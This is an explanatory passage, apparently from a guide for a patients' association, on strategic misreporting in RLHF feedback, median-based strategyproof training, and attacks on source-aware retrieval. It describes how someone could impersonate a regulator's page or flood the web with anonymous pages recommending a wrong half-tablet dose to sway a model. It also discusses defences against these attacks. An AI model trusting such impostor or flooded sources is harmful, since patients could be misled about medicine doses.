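Even members who mean no harm may distort the result by exaggerating to get their way. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem mathematically in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They call a training method *strategyproof* if nobody can get a model that suits them better by misreporting their preferences.

One of their examples fits the association well. Ana cares only about how much of an answer comes from the leaflet, and Ben only about how much comes from the forum. Answer A scores 0.5 on each, while answer B scores 0.75 for the leaflet and 0 for the forum. If both are honest, A wins with a total benefit of 1, compared with 0.75 for B. Now suppose Ana pretends that forum material harms her, so that A seems worth nothing to her. B then wins, with a reported total of 0.75 to A's 0.5. Ana's lie raises her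 real benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and reduces Ben's from 0.5 to 0.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a single strategic rater can make one existing method almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. They also proved a limit on fully strategyproof methods, which give raters no incentive to misreport their preferences. With *k* raters, any such method can end up delivering no more than 1/*k* of the best achievable benefit, or one percent for a hundred raters.

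The proof treats the training method as a voting rule and applies a version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result in social choice theory. Under this version, a strategyproof rule must either always obey one fixed voter or only ever choose between two fixed options. The outcome is terrible if everyone else wants the opposite of what that voter wants, or if nobody likes either option. Most real communities wouldn't face these worst cases, but no amount of extra data rules them out.

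So Kleine Buening and colleagues settle for approximate protection. Their method estimates a separate reward for each person, along with the range of rewards that the person's ratings could plausibly support. It takes the median across people for each feature of an answer, then trains the model to do well even under the least favourable estimates in those ranges. Leaving out constants and some smaller factors, the total loss from using the median and from imperfect estimates is at most about

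$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where *d* is the number of features, *k* the number of people and *n* the number of comparisons each person makes. More people shrink the first part but enlarge the second. If the membership doubles, each member has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing. Several hundred members who each rate a handful of answers would get almost no guarantee.

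Because the approach takes a single estimate from each person, somebody who submits 100 bad ratings still counts as one person. This side effect could reduce the effect of the kind of poisoning that Hillel and colleagues describe, but nobody has tried the combination, and it would depend on each member having only one account.

The theory also assumes that a model can vary every feature independently. This assumption fails if the features are the shares of an answer that come from each source, because increasing the forum's share reduces the share left for other sources. The theory also assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of features. The paper contains proofs but no experiments, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on a real language model.

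For the association, the median's biggest drawback would be the minority's loss of influence. In the earlier example about side effects, the forum's average share was 22 percent, but its median share would be only 10. Twenty people couldn't move that median, whether they were manipulators or patients telling the truth. Giving up the minority's influence just to prevent exaggeration would be a poor trade when deciding how much room people's experiences get, at least while members know each other and have little to gain by lying.

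### Impostors and copies

Someone who can't influence the ratings can still tamper with the sources. They might publish a page that impersonates the medicines regulator and gives any dose they choose, and a model that has learned to trust the regulator may treat that dose as reliable.

Khan and colleagues found that models usually treated different names for the same outlet similarly when the names looked alike. This helps when the names are genuine, but they warn that it could also help an impostor with a similar name. Models can also fail to recognise the real source. GPT-4.1 Nano often passed over Associated Press Fact Check when shown its X handle. It did so about as often when shown the address of its X page, but not when shown the outlet's ordinary web address.

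The association should have the search component, rather than the model, identify each source. The search component has each document's address, so it can look up that exact address in the association's list and attach the matching label, regardless of what the page claims to be. This would stop a fake leaflet on an unknown website from being labelled as genuine, but it wouldn't catch a forum user who falsely claims to be a nurse, because that post really does come from the forum.

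Flooding doesn't require a false name. When Schuster and colleagues repeated a claim that had no source, most models switched from favouring a competing claim with a named source to favouring the repeated one. Someone could therefore fill the web with anonymous pages recommending half a tablet and hope that the search component fetches several of them.

The fine-tuning remedy described earlier has the best evidence of any of these defences, though it has been tested only on tidy tables. Removing copies before the model sees them should also help, but Schuster and colleagues caution against doing so without considering the source. If a supplement seller has copied the regulator's leaflet, a filter that ignores the source might keep the seller's page and delete the original. The association's filter should group the copies and keep the one from the source that members trust most on the topic.

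People are vulnerable to repetition too. Psychologists have found that hearing a claim just once more makes people judge it more accurate, even when a credible source contradicts it. Members who keep seeing the half dose online may start to believe it and honestly raise their ratings of the sites that recommend it. Deleting copies of the claim from the model's input wouldn't reverse those changes. The pharmacist's checks could still catch the error, because they don't depend on how often anyone has read the claim.
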